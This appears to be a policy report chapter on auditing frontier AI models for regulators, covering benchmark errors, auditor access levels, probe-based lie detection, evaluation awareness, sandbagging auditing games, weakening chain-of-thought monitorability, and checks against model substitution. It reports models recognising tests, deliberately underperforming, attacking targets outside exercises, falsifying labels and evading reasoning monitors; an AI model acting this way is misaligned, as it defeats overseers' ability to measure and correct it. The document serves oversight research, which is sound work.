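A benchmark can match a legal duty well and still contain mistakes. SWE-bench Verified gives models 500 real software problems and runs automated tests on their solutions. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. It reported that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the benchmark, had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. The 59.4% does not apply to the other 362 problems, because OpenAI had selected the 138 as suspicious. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training.

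FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, also had errors. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs it, released a corrected version in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Professional developers had screened the SWE-bench Verified problems and expert mathematicians had written the FrontierMath ones, but the errors remained until someone rechecked individual problems.

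Errors like these can put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. Suppose Tern can solve 60% of Calder's hacking tasks, but a fifth of the tasks it can solve have faulty grading that marks correct answers wrong. Tern will score 48%, just under the 50% that would trigger extra safeguards. Rerunning the test would repeat the error, so a regulator should have an expert read a sample of the failed and successful attempts.

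### What a good score can support

Compliance tools are most useful for repeating and comparing measurements. If Calder replaces a filter and Tern's resistance to malicious prompts falls from 0.85 to 0.60 on the same tests, the regulator has a specific change to ask about. When the report links each score to an article and a named benchmark, the regulator can also challenge that link. This is much harder when a company chooses its own tests for a safety report and gives no reasons.

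A good benchmark score is a poor substitute for a finding of compliance, partly because Article 55 regulates what Calder does as well as how Tern performs. Calder must use evaluation methods that reflect the state of the art, so it could breach that duty by using an outdated test, even if Tern did well on it. If Tern did badly on an excellent test, Calder could still meet the duty, provided it then dealt with the risk. A benchmark score also cannot show that Calder reported an incident on time.

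Guldimann and colleagues state that COMPL-AI is not official auditing software and that its results have no binding legal meaning. Buscemi and colleagues ask which authority, if any, should confirm that a test addresses the legal article its developer names. Until an authority does so, a regulator who relies on a test suite is relying on its developers' reading of the law. A bad score is easier to use, because it can justify asking Calder for the logs even if the legal questions remain unsettled.

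## Experiments on how much access an auditor needs

Compliance suites such as COMPL-AI, like most outside evaluations, send prompts to a model and score its replies. Casper and colleagues argue that such black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Other researchers have since tried to measure what deeper access adds, and their results depend heavily on what the auditor is looking for.

### The case against black-box audits

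An auditor who sees only a model's outputs depends on the questions she thinks to ask. A company that knows those questions can train its model to answer them well without fixing the underlying problem. For example, if the company learns that an auditor will send the model pairs of CVs that differ only in whether the name is a man's or a woman's, it can train the model to rate each pair equally. The model may still favour men when it writes references. Casper and colleagues similarly argue that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning is biased.

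White-box access also makes it faster to search for failures. Suppose Tern refuses a request that is 20 word fragments long, and the auditor wants to know whether changing one fragment would get an answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 fragments, there are about 2 million possible changes. Through an API, she has to guess which ones to try. If she has the weights, she can compute a gradient, which estimates how much each of the 2 million changes would raise the chance of an answer. This takes one pass through the network and back, and she can then test the most promising few hundred. She can also alter Tern's activations directly and look for failures that no prompt she knew would trigger.

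This argument is about which techniques each kind of access permits, not how many more problems an auditor would find by using them. Companies have argued that auditors do not need these techniques. In its 2021 lobbying on the draft AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues cite this claim and call it unsubstantiated.

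### An auditing game

One way to test such claims is an auditing game, in which researchers plant a flaw in a model and see whether auditors can find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran one on a language model with a hidden objective in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, while a fourth team with only API access did not.

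The result is consistent with the case for deeper access, but one team's failure is weak evidence of how often black-box auditors fail. Even if teams with only API access succeeded 90% of the time, one in ten would fail. This team may also have been less skilled or less lucky than the others, and a different objective might have been easier to detect from outside. The three successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so the comparison does not show how much each helped.

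Measuring success rates would take many more people. If 80% of teams succeed with deep access and 40% without it, an experimenter needs about 23 teams in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference, and few researchers could recruit 46 teams of skilled auditors.

### Replacing the auditors with software

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, avoided this problem by using small neural networks, called probes, as their auditors. They trained each probe on examples with known answers and then tested it on new ones. They varied three resources together:

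- **access**, from the model's output alone to its hidden layers, the successive stages of calculation between input and output
- **data**, the number of queries or transcripts available to the auditor
- **compute**, measured by the number of adjustable values in the probe

The researchers ran each combination 64 times on each of three tasks. They could then look for combinations that gave equally good audits, such as deep access with few queries and shallow access with many. Where such pairs exist, an auditor can trade one resource for another. The researchers treat their scores as a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve with the same resources, because someone might design a better probe.

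### Fairness gaps

In the first task, the probes estimated how differently a model treats two groups. If a lending program approves 60% of applicants from one group and 45% from the other, its fairness gap is 15 percentage points. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small programs that each took five numbers and returned a yes-or-no answer. They allowed the probes between 4 and 100 queries per estimate.

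More queries cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, as long as the probe was reasonably large. A larger probe cut it by 2 to 10 points, depending on the number of queries. Deeper access cut it by only 1 to 3 points.

A fairness gap is the difference between two averages of a model's outputs, which the auditor can already see. Without a probe or any other look inside the lending program, she could send it 50 applicants from each group and compare the approval rates. Her estimate of the gap would have a standard error of about 10 points, which would fall to about 1 point with 5,000 applicants from each group.

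For this task, the evidence favours Google's position. But the measure is narrow, and a gap of zero would not rule out the biased reasoning that worries Casper and colleagues.

### Manipulated answers

In the second task, the developer cheats by returning the model's response to a different loan applicant from the one the auditor asked about. Goyal and colleagues simulated this with 1,500 more small programs. They chose a substitute who resembled the original applicant but received the opposite decision with similar confidence, so the false answer would look plausible.

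The probes were scored by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen manipulated answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

Probes given only the yes-or-no decision scored about 0.5, regardless of their size or how many queries they had. "Approved" is a believable answer for almost any applicant, so an auditor would have to learn the whole model to know that it was wrong for a particular one. Averaged over all amounts of data and compute, access to the model's raw score added 0.08, and access to the last hidden layer added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first added 0.05, plausibly because it retains details of the input that later layers have lost.

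These gains bring the average to about 0.69, which is far from reliable. The average includes probes that had only one query per model and did little better than chance. More queries helped, up to about 100 per model, but only if the probe had access to more than the decision.

A developer willing to falsify a decision might also falsify the hidden-layer values. Goyal and colleagues expect this to be harder, because the false values would have to be consistent from layer to layer. An auditor would need many samples and a sophisticated probe to notice an inconsistency, and she would still have to establish that the company was running the right model.

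### Lies told on instruction

The third task used real language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters, whose weights anyone can download. Each model received a user's question about whether a statement was true or false, and a separate instruction either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. The probes received the question and the reply, but not the instruction.

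The table gives the average AUROC for the largest probes. "Word probabilities" summarize the probabilities the model assigned to each fragment of its reply, and the hidden layer is the one closest to the output.

| Model | Reply text, 3,000 transcripts | Text and word probabilities, 3,000 | One hidden layer added, 100 | One hidden layer added, 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.798 | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.961 |
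| Gemma | 0.925 | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.984 |
| Llama | 0.877 | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.984 |
| Qwen | 0.855 | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.996 |
| Average | 0.863 | 0.904 | 0.924 | 0.981 |

With 3,000 transcripts but no hidden layers, the average score was 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 that the probes reached with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. With 3,000 transcripts and that layer, the probes scored 0.98. Goyal and colleagues conclude that more data does not, on average, replace access to a model's internals.

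That conclusion depends on Qwen. For the other three models, the averages are 0.910 for 3,000 transcripts without the hidden layer and 0.905 for 100 transcripts with it. Choosing the larger set of transcripts would give an auditor better results on Mistral but much worse results on Qwen. A regulator that based its access rules on an experiment with one model could therefore require too much or too little access from the maker of another.

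Access beyond the first available layer helped much less. Five more hidden layers raised the average from 0.981 to 0.993, although Mistral gained more than the others. A probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. Compute in this experiment means the size of the detector, so the result is not evidence about how much compute an evaluator should use to elicit Tern's hacking ability.

The text-only scores probably understate what a black-box auditor could do. The probes received a compressed count of the words in each reply, without their order, and could not look anything up. A person with an encyclopaedia could catch many of these lies, because each was a wrong answer to a true-or-false question. She would have more trouble if Calder's model lied about itself, because she could not look up what it knew or intended.

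### New kinds of lies

Goyal and colleagues also tested the same probes on kinds of lies that were not in the probes' training data. In the first set, a model falsely denied knowing the answer after the user stated a harmful purpose. In the second, a user with a harmful purpose asked a multiple-choice question, and the model picked a different answer from the one it gave under neutral conditions. In the third, the model claimed the opposite of its usual description of itself.

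With full access to the hidden layers and 3,000 transcripts, the probes averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on but only 0.67 on the new kinds. If the scores for lies and honest replies follow bell curves of equal width, a detector at 0.99 can catch 95% of lies while wrongly flagging 5% of honest replies. At 0.67, it would catch 62% and wrongly flag 38%.

Suppose an auditor checks 10,000 of Tern's replies and 100 of them are lies. The detector at 0.99 would flag 95 lies and 495 honest replies, few enough that she might be able to review them by hand. The detector at 0.67 would miss 38 lies and flag the other 62 along with 3,762 honest replies.

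More transcripts and more access did not reliably help. With full access, the average score on new kinds of lies fell from 0.70 with 300 transcripts to 0.67 with 3,000. On the multiple-choice lies, the Llama probes scored 0.57 with word probabilities and 0.49, no better than guessing, with all the hidden layers. Not all probes failed, since the Qwen probes reached 0.74 on the same kind of lie and 0.87 on false denials of knowledge.

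Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes learned something specific to their training examples, perhaps traces of the instruction to lie. This would explain why the Llama probes performed best on false self-descriptions, the only new set in which the model could also be instructed to lie.

The difference between 0.99 and 0.67 matters because a real auditor has no labeled collection of Tern's spontaneous lies. She can instruct Tern to lie, train a detector on the results, and then use it to look for spontaneous lies. Until she has shown that the detector works on spontaneous lies, finding none is weak evidence that Tern is honest, even if Calder has given her access to every layer.

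The experiment has other limits. Two of the tasks used tiny programs that were trained on synthetic data and are nothing like Tern. The third used full-sized language models, but with benchmark questions and only one audit objective. No probe involved retraining a model, inspecting its training data or choosing the next question based on the last answer. The study therefore does not test the techniques for which Casper and colleagues most want white-box access, and it cannot explain why three of the four teams in the auditing game succeeded.

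Even so, auditors and companies can use the experiment's results to negotiate access. If Calder refuses to reveal Tern's hidden layers for a fairness audit, the auditor can reasonably accept 100 times as many queries instead. If she suspects that Calder is manipulating its answers, no number of yes-or-no decisions will be enough. Goyal and colleagues recommend that rules specify access, data and compute together for each purpose. Negotiating access matters most to evaluators who need a company's consent. The European Commission can order whatever access suits its evaluation.

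### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues propose common names for what a company provides. They divide what an evaluator needs into access to the model, information about it, and time, and combine the first two into three access levels, AL1 to AL3. In their view, each level matches one of the standards that the Code of Practice gives for "appropriate" access. In a paper for RUSI, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) adopt the same levels and describe their contents in more detail.

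| Level | What the evaluator receives | When it might be suitable | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Queries and outputs, with basic documentation | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk | "Best practice" |
| AL2, grey-box | Word probabilities, some retraining, and details of training, safeguards and test results | A significant jump in capability | "The state of the art" |
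| AL3, white-box | Weights, activations, gradients and training data, with full development records | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the evaluation | "More innovative" processes |

Black-box access (AL1) can be more useful than its name suggests, because Charnock and colleagues use the term even when evaluators can see a model's chain of thought and query a version that does not refuse requests. Evaluators without pre-release access have to test the public product. Its safeguards may hide what the model can do, and its usage limits may prevent them from collecting enough results to reach a conclusion.

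The time evaluators get varies independently of their access level. Charnock and colleagues found that some evaluators got no time before release, while others got more than 20 working days. An evaluator with Tern's weights for three days may learn less than one with API access for a month, so a company that reports "AL3 access" should also report the dates. Charnock and colleagues also want evaluators to keep access to the model version they tested after the company replaces it, so that others can repeat the work.

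They based these levels on published reports, earlier research and discussions with experts, and matched them to the Code using their own interpretation. The experiment on lies suggests that the levels could be divided more finely. In the RUSI version, AL2 includes selected activations and AL3 includes all of them. For Llama and Qwen, a single hidden layer gave nearly all the benefit, so an auditor looking for lies might gain little from AL3. The auditor would still need AL3 to look for dangerous abilities with methods that require full control of the weights.

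### What companies stand to lose

Companies resist deep access partly to protect trade secrets. Word probabilities, a form of grey-box access, can let an outsider work out a model's size and parts of its design. Charnock and colleagues add that an evaluator who works for several developers could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. If Calder's evaluator also tests a rival's model next month, a non-disclosure agreement can stop her from passing on files, but she will still remember what she learned.

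Theft of the weights is more serious because the thief would have a working copy of the model and could remove its safeguards. Hurel and colleagues cite Meta's LLaMA. In February 2023 Meta gave the model to approved outside researchers without adequate controls on the files. The full model, including its weights, appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, and Meta could not recall the copies. Even without stealing anything, an evaluator who can query a version of a model that never refuses could use it to plan a cyberattack.

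The third objection is privacy. Training data and records of users' conversations can contain personal information. An auditor who wants to know whether Tern has memorised medical records may have to search the training data for them, which exposes those records to another person.

These risks are real, but not all of them come from deep access. Goyal and colleagues note that people have used ordinary APIs to extract training data and to train imitations of a model. Most of the incidents Hurel and colleagues describe did not involve evaluators. The closest case is LLaMA, where the failure was handing over the files without enough control. A company can avoid this and still allow white-box tests.

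### Secure access

RUSI's taskforce set out to make deeper access acceptable to companies. Hurel and colleagues held three workshops and a set of interviews, involving 39 experts in all, some of them from AI companies. Hurel and colleagues then rated seven types of access against a list of security risks such as theft, tampering and stolen passwords. The ability to change a model's weights was rated worst overall, because an intruder could remove safeguards or insert a backdoor. Queries were among the safest, but still carried a high risk of helping someone bypass the model's safeguards.

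The ratings are expert judgements, which the paper calls indicative. Google supported the project. The paper considers access only for independent evaluators, not for regulators.

For an evaluator who needs Tern's weights, the proposed controls would work roughly like this:

1. Calder screens the evaluator and agrees a written scope, with rules on confidentiality and on deleting data afterwards.
2. It places the weights in a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer's hardware, in a setup from which nobody can export them.
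3. The evaluator logs in with a physical security key and can reach only what her tests require.
4. Calder records her sessions and reviews them for signs of copying.
5. Her account expires automatically on the last day, and Calder checks that no other route remains open.

Casper and colleagues call a similar arrangement "de facto white-box access". The auditor can run any process on the model, including retraining, but cannot copy its weights. Some companies may prefer to bring evaluators onto their premises and give them employee-like access.

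The lie-detection experiment suggests that little data may have to leave the company. Goyal and colleagues reduced each hidden layer to 256 numbers per reply. For one layer and 3,000 replies, that is 768,000 numbers, or about 1.5 megabytes at two bytes each. The weights of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model take up about 140 gigabytes at the same precision, roughly 90,000 times as much. Calder could release a file of that size without releasing anything close to a copy of Tern, although the auditor would need some assurance that the numbers came from Tern.

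Charnock and colleagues say that tools for private access must become more efficient before evaluators can rely on them for very large computations. Some secure enclaves also require all parties to be online at the same time. Supervising the work takes staff who understand both security and AI, and Calder may need the same people for its release. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and using standard terms, so that companies do not negotiate every contract from scratch.

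They also argue that the benefits of wider access may outweigh the drawbacks, since companies often undergo outside assessment voluntarily. But those companies mostly chose to give limited access, so their behaviour is poor evidence that they would gain from granting more.

Logging sessions for security can also conflict with the independence of the test, because Calder would learn from the logs what the evaluator was looking for. The Commission can have the logging switched off, but an evaluator whom Calder hires has no such right. She could ask that an outside body keep the logs and open them only if somebody suspects a leak. Calder would then have to trust that body with a record of how to defeat Tern's safeguards.

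## Models that behave differently under test

An auditor who has Tern's weights, its logs and plenty of time can still misjudge it if it behaves differently during testing. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to tell a test from real use. A test result predicts later behaviour only if the model would act the same way in the same situation outside the test.

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 1,000 chances to exceed its permissions, and it never takes one. By the rule of three (3/n), the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.3%. But if the model recognises 90% of the tests and always behaves well in those, only about 100 tests provide evidence about real use, and the bound rises to 3%. If it recognises all 1,000, the tests put no upper bound on its failure rate in real use.

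### Recognising a test and acting on it

Tern might work through a fake inbox, write in its reasoning that the emails look invented, and then do what it would have done anyway. It might instead leave a confidential file alone because it expects a grader to check, so the test would overstate how well it behaves. Or it might answer hacking questions wrongly to keep its score below the 50% that triggers Calder's extra safeguards. Researchers call this deliberate underperformance sandbagging.

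Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse, if it treats everything in the test as unreal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the company's new flagship model, includes an example from the UK AI Security Institute. In simulated hacking exercises that did not mention internet access, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. Its reasoning often discussed whether the surroundings were simulated. The institute does not yet know how much this influenced the attacks.

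OpenAI uses the broader term "metagaming" for reasoning about grading or oversight that is not part of the task's scenario. A model can also do this in real use. If Tern obeys the bank's rules only because it expects someone to read its logs, it may stop obeying them when it thinks nobody will read the logs.

### How researchers measure awareness

The simplest way to find out whether a model can tell a test from real use is to ask it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing. If a model's ratings of test and real transcripts follow bell curves of equal width, a model at 0.89 can identify 81% of tests while mistaking 19% of real conversations for tests. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better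 than its predecessors.

Li and colleagues treat a model's ability to spot a test when asked as an upper bound, because a model that fails when asked is unlikely to succeed unprompted. The bound fails if the model answers dishonestly, and nobody has tested whether models do. The choice of questions and transcripts also affects the result. A fixed set of questions understated some models' scores by up to 0.08, and which model wrote a real-use transcript explained 11% of the variation in how test-like the transcript seemed. A regulator should compare two companies' figures only if both used the same transcripts and chose suitable questions for each model.

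Evaluators can also read the chain of thought for remarks about being tested. This catches awareness that arises without a prompt, but only if the model writes it down. A search for obvious words may miss written remarks too. OpenAI's researchers needed extensive manual review to notice that one model increasingly used "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be monitoring or grading it.

The third method is to train a probe on a model's activations from tests and from real use. It can work even when the model writes nothing, but outside evaluators rarely have access to a leading model's internals. The probe may also learn to detect something incidental, such as the tidy layout of exam questions. The lie detectors in Goyal and colleagues' experiment similarly did poorly on new kinds of lies.

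### Rising figures

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published a study of training models not to "scheme", or covertly pursue misaligned goals. The training cut covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%. OpenAI warned that the models' growing ability to recognise tests might have distorted the results, as did Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025).

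The study also followed an experimental training run that included no safety training. During the run, the model became more likely to write that it was in an alignment test (a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend), with the rate rising from 2% to 20.6% of such tests. The training tasks included no alignment tests, so the model did not learn this by practising on them. The increase seems to have come from training meant to improve the model's abilities.

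OpenAI's system card for Astra gives newer figures:

| Model | Setting | Runs with stated awareness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, maximum reasoning effort | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Replayed coding tasks | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Replayed coding tasks | 9.6% |
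| Several earlier models | The original coding tasks | 0.76% |

Apollo had three days to test Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, given Astra's awareness of being tested and the short testing period.

Anthropic's models show a similar pattern. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 stated that it was being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, and its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes their awareness of testing as significant and not always verbalised. A model can also mention tests less often while still recognising them. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less than its predecessor did, although other analysis suggested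 that it could often recognise them.

### Looking for sandbagging

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran an auditing game in which the planted flaw was deliberate underperformance. Most of the researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute. A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests. The red team could switch off the underperformance, so it knew what those two models were capable of. The other three did not deliberately underperform, though two had harmless quirks such as changing language mid-answer.

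A blue team of three or four people then had to identify the sandbagging models. In the first phase it had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and probe activations. In the second it had another 80 hours and could retrain the models.

| | Without retraining | With retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging models caught | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Honest models wrongly flagged | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
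| Models classified correctly | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Tossing a coin for each model would classify 2.5 models correctly on average. After the first phase, the blue team was confident that only one model was fit for release, and that model was a sandbagger. The activation probes correctly flagged it, but they also raised false alarms, and the team did not trust them enough to rely on them.

Retraining was the most successful method. Taylor and colleagues found that training on a single correct worked example from a test restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. The blue team did not have time to try this on every model and task. Later analysis suggests that doing so would have helped the team catch the second sandbagging model and clear another honest one. But retraining also improved some honest models, so a higher score after retraining does not prove that a model was sandbagging.

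A regulator can make many decisions without knowing why a model's test score rose. If Tern's hacking score rises from 40% to 62% after it sees one worked example, Tern is capable enough to trigger Calder's extra safeguards, whether it was sandbagging or had misunderstood the task. But the regulator would need to know the cause before concluding that Tern had misled anyone.

The game had only one blue team and a handful of models, too few to show how well auditors would usually do. The red team also trained the models directly to underperform, which may make the underperformance easier to remove than sandbagging that a model develops on its own. Examples from other kinds of task did not remove the underperformance, so evaluators need correct answers to the kind of task they are testing. These may be hard to get once a model surpasses human experts.

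### When written reasoning becomes less informative

Reading a model's reasoning is the most direct way to find out why it failed a task. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) says that Astra's "monitorability has decreased" relative to GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well a person or program can detect misbehaviour from what a model writes and does. Astra's chain of thought tends to be shorter, is less likely to contain incriminating information, and is more under the model's control.

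The UK AI Security Institute measured two of the abilities behind this change. Astra followed instructions about how to write its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Without writing any reasoning, Astra could solve about half of the maths problems that take a person 31 minutes, while GPT-5.6 Sol could do the same only for problems that take less than 4 minutes. The institute cautions that it did not test whether Astra evades monitors, and that Astra may have seen some of the maths problems in training.

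OpenAI tested whether it could detect a model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms. When it told Astra to underperform without being noticed, a program that read the model's reasoning missed most cases on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge. The same program had caught almost every case with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that tried to sandbag covertly.

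Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says that monitoring of the model's use inside the company found no sandbagging. Astra's results do not refute this, because Anthropic's model and monitors are different from OpenAI's. But a regulator who reads a clean monitoring report should still ask what share of known cases the monitors catch.

OpenAI gives several reasons not to overreact. Its findings come largely from tests in which it instructed Astra to evade monitoring, and Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. It found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, so misbehaviour that needs long reasoning should still leave traces. Monitors that also had access to the model's actions were much better at catching sabotage. These are good reasons to keep using monitors, although the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol relies partly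 on tests that Astra may have recognised. OpenAI also says the results show that auditing methods need to go beyond the chain of thought.

Outside evaluators may see even less than the company does. In the institute's long simulated hacking runs, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries that users normally receive were missing.

Some experts worry more about what other companies will do. Fortune (2026) reports that they are concerned about Astra's use of looped Transformers, a design that passes text through the same layers several times, so the model does more of its work before writing anything. OpenAI is "quite confident" that the design did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting nonprofit, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. A regulator could use such a standard to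 check whether detection rates had fallen from one model to the next.

### Tests that are harder to recognise

Evaluators can make invented scenarios more realistic, or start from records of real use. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each redo the last step with simulated tools. Astra's runs received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. To check the realism, OpenAI had another model compare each original run with a simulated one and pick the real one. It picked Astra's simulated run 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart.

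OpenAI then left out every task in which either model had mentioned being tested, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This is better evidence than a good score on an invented scenario because the tasks came from real work, but the models may have recognised some tests without saying so. OpenAI also judged misbehaviour partly from the chain of thought, which had become less informative in Astra, so some of the fall may be due to the monitor missing misbehaviour.

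Replaying old tasks has other limits. Li and colleagues found that real conversations kept traces of the model that first took part in them, even after another model had rewritten the last several messages. Old records cannot cover uses that begin after a new model is released, and an outside evaluator needs the company's cooperation to use those records.

Training a model not to mention tests is risky. OpenAI warns that training against the chain of thought may teach a model to avoid detection, so the model could stop mentioning tests while still recognizing them.

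With white-box access, researchers can instead weaken a model's internal activity associated with recognising tests and rerun the tests. thezvi relays Anthropic's finding that this modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour in Claude Opus 4.6. This suggests that awareness of being tested had improved the model's scores somewhat, but the intervention may also have disturbed other parts of its reasoning.

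### Whether awareness changes behaviour

A model that notices a test may still behave as it otherwise would. In one of OpenAI's tests, a model could give a safety board a false copy of its survey answers. The model reasoned more about oversight as training went on, but its rate of misbehaviour was about the same at the end as at the start. A regulator therefore cannot dismiss a test just because the model recognised it.

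In other cases, awareness did matter. In the 2025 study, removing or inserting remarks about being tested in models' reasoning changed how often the models acted covertly. OpenAI also ran two versions of a test that differed only in whether a high or a low score would block the model's release. References to being tested increased over training only when a high score would block release, which gave the model a reason to underperform.

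In a test about falsifying records, metagaming fell from 54.9% of runs late in o3's ability training to 2.7% in the released model, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have learned not to write about being graded. OpenAI was still working on how to distinguish between these explanations.

A regulator could ask Calder for a paired experiment. Evaluators would give Tern the same 1,000 tasks twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once without. If Tern misbehaved in 2% of the tasks with the signs and 6% of those without, the difference of 4 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.9, would be strong evidence that the signs had changed its behaviour. A third version of the tasks, with equally large but irrelevant edits, would show whether rewriting them had caused the difference. An outside evaluator could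 do this through an API.

Equal rates could mean that Tern ignored the signs, or that it recognised both sets as tests. The evaluators could ask Tern to distinguish the second set from real conversations, but they would have to trust its answers. They could check more directly by weakening Tern's internal signals of test awareness and repeating both sets, but they would need white-box access.

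## Checking that the tested model is the one in use

Even if Tern behaves the same in tests as in real use, an audit's results apply only to the weights, safeguards and tools that the evaluators tested. Six weeks later, Calder may be serving a retrained version, a compressed copy or a different model under the same name, and the bank's customers would still see the same chat window.

### Drift and substitution

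Version drift is change that comes from ordinary product maintenance. Calder might retrain Tern every month and let the name "Tern" refer to the newest version. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has short model names that also "update over time", according to its documentation as quoted in the Japanese blog post *Claude Opus 4.8がnerfされた可能性の検証v2*. Customers who want a fixed version must give its full name, and even then the tool may switch to another model when the one they named is overloaded.

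Deliberate substitution means secretly serving a different model from the advertised one. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, explain that providers can save money by serving a smaller model or a quantised copy, whose weights have been rounded to fewer bits. A middleman may also make the substitution. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning about routing services that do this to save money.

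A regulator should check for drift and deliberate substitution in different ways. If Tern has drifted, Calder's own version records will probably show it. If Calder is substituting models on purpose, it may falsify the records, or recognise an auditor's questions and send only those to the real Tern.

A developer can change a model's behavior without changing its name or main weights. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it included a safeguard that made the model worse at helping people develop leading language models. The system card, as quoted by the developer Simon Willison (2026), said the safeguard would "not be visible to the user". Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* lists the methods as changing the prompt, adjusting the model's activations, or light retraining. After complaints, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff", and it switched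 to a visible fallback to an older model, Opus 4.8.

Fallbacks also complicate independent testing. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that professional testers could not easily tell whether they were getting the full model or a lesser one under the same name. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%.

### A fingerprint of the weights

The simplest check uses a hash, the same kind of short string that reveals edits to a test log. During the audit, Calder computes a hash of Tern's weights in front of the evaluator, who records it. Months later, an inspector computes the hash of the weights on the computers that serve customers. If a single bit has changed, the two hashes will not match. Hashing a 140-gigabyte file at one gigabyte a second takes less than two and a half minutes.

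The inspector has to run a trusted program on Calder's computers, but she does not need to copy or view the weights. She should also hash the system prompt, the filters and the settings. Otherwise she would miss a change like Fable 5's, because a new prompt does not alter the weights.

A matching hash proves only that the audited file is on the computer the inspector checked. Calder could keep that file on an idle machine and answer customers with another model. A mismatch is also hard to interpret, because rounding the weights changes the hash as completely as replacing the model does.

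### Comparing outputs

An evaluator can instead test the replies that customers receive. She saves the audited version's replies to a set of prompts, later sends the same prompts to the public service, and measures how much the two sets of replies differ. To check whether chance could explain the difference, she pools the replies, splits them at random into two new sets, and measures again. If she does this 1,000 times and the original difference is larger than 95% of the random ones, she has evidence of a change.

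Checking that the tested model is the one in use requires only black-box access and a trustworthy reference sample, but it works poorly against subtle changes. In earlier research that Cai and colleagues cite, a text classifier could tell different models apart about 98% of the time, and larger from smaller versions of one model about 80% of the time. When Cai and colleagues used a text classifier to distinguish four models from their quantised copies, it was right about half the time, no better than guessing.

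The researchers' statistical test did little better. For smaller models, it detected a quantised copy less than 20% of the time. It worked better on larger models, but when the researchers simulated a provider that sent only 20% of requests to the quantised copy, the detection rate fell to about 5%, the same as the test's false-alarm rate. Benchmarks were no more useful, since Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a test of general knowledge and its quantised copy scored 77.8%.

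Output probabilities give a stronger signal, but they require grey-box access and a reference copy of the model. The probabilities also vary slightly with the hardware and software. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tests 16 models from 10 families and tries to detect whether a service has replaced the model completely and to estimate what share of requests it diverts.

A provider can defeat any of these tests if it recognises the prompts. The evaluator should therefore write new prompts and send them from ordinary customer accounts. She will also need continued access to the audited version to collect its replies to the same prompts for comparison.

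### Re-running a random sample

A regulator can check real traffic by repeating some of it:

1. Calder logs every request with its reply, the model version, the settings and the random seed, the number that fixes the model's random choices.
2. At the end of each day it sends the regulator a hash of the log, so that it cannot edit entries later without detection.
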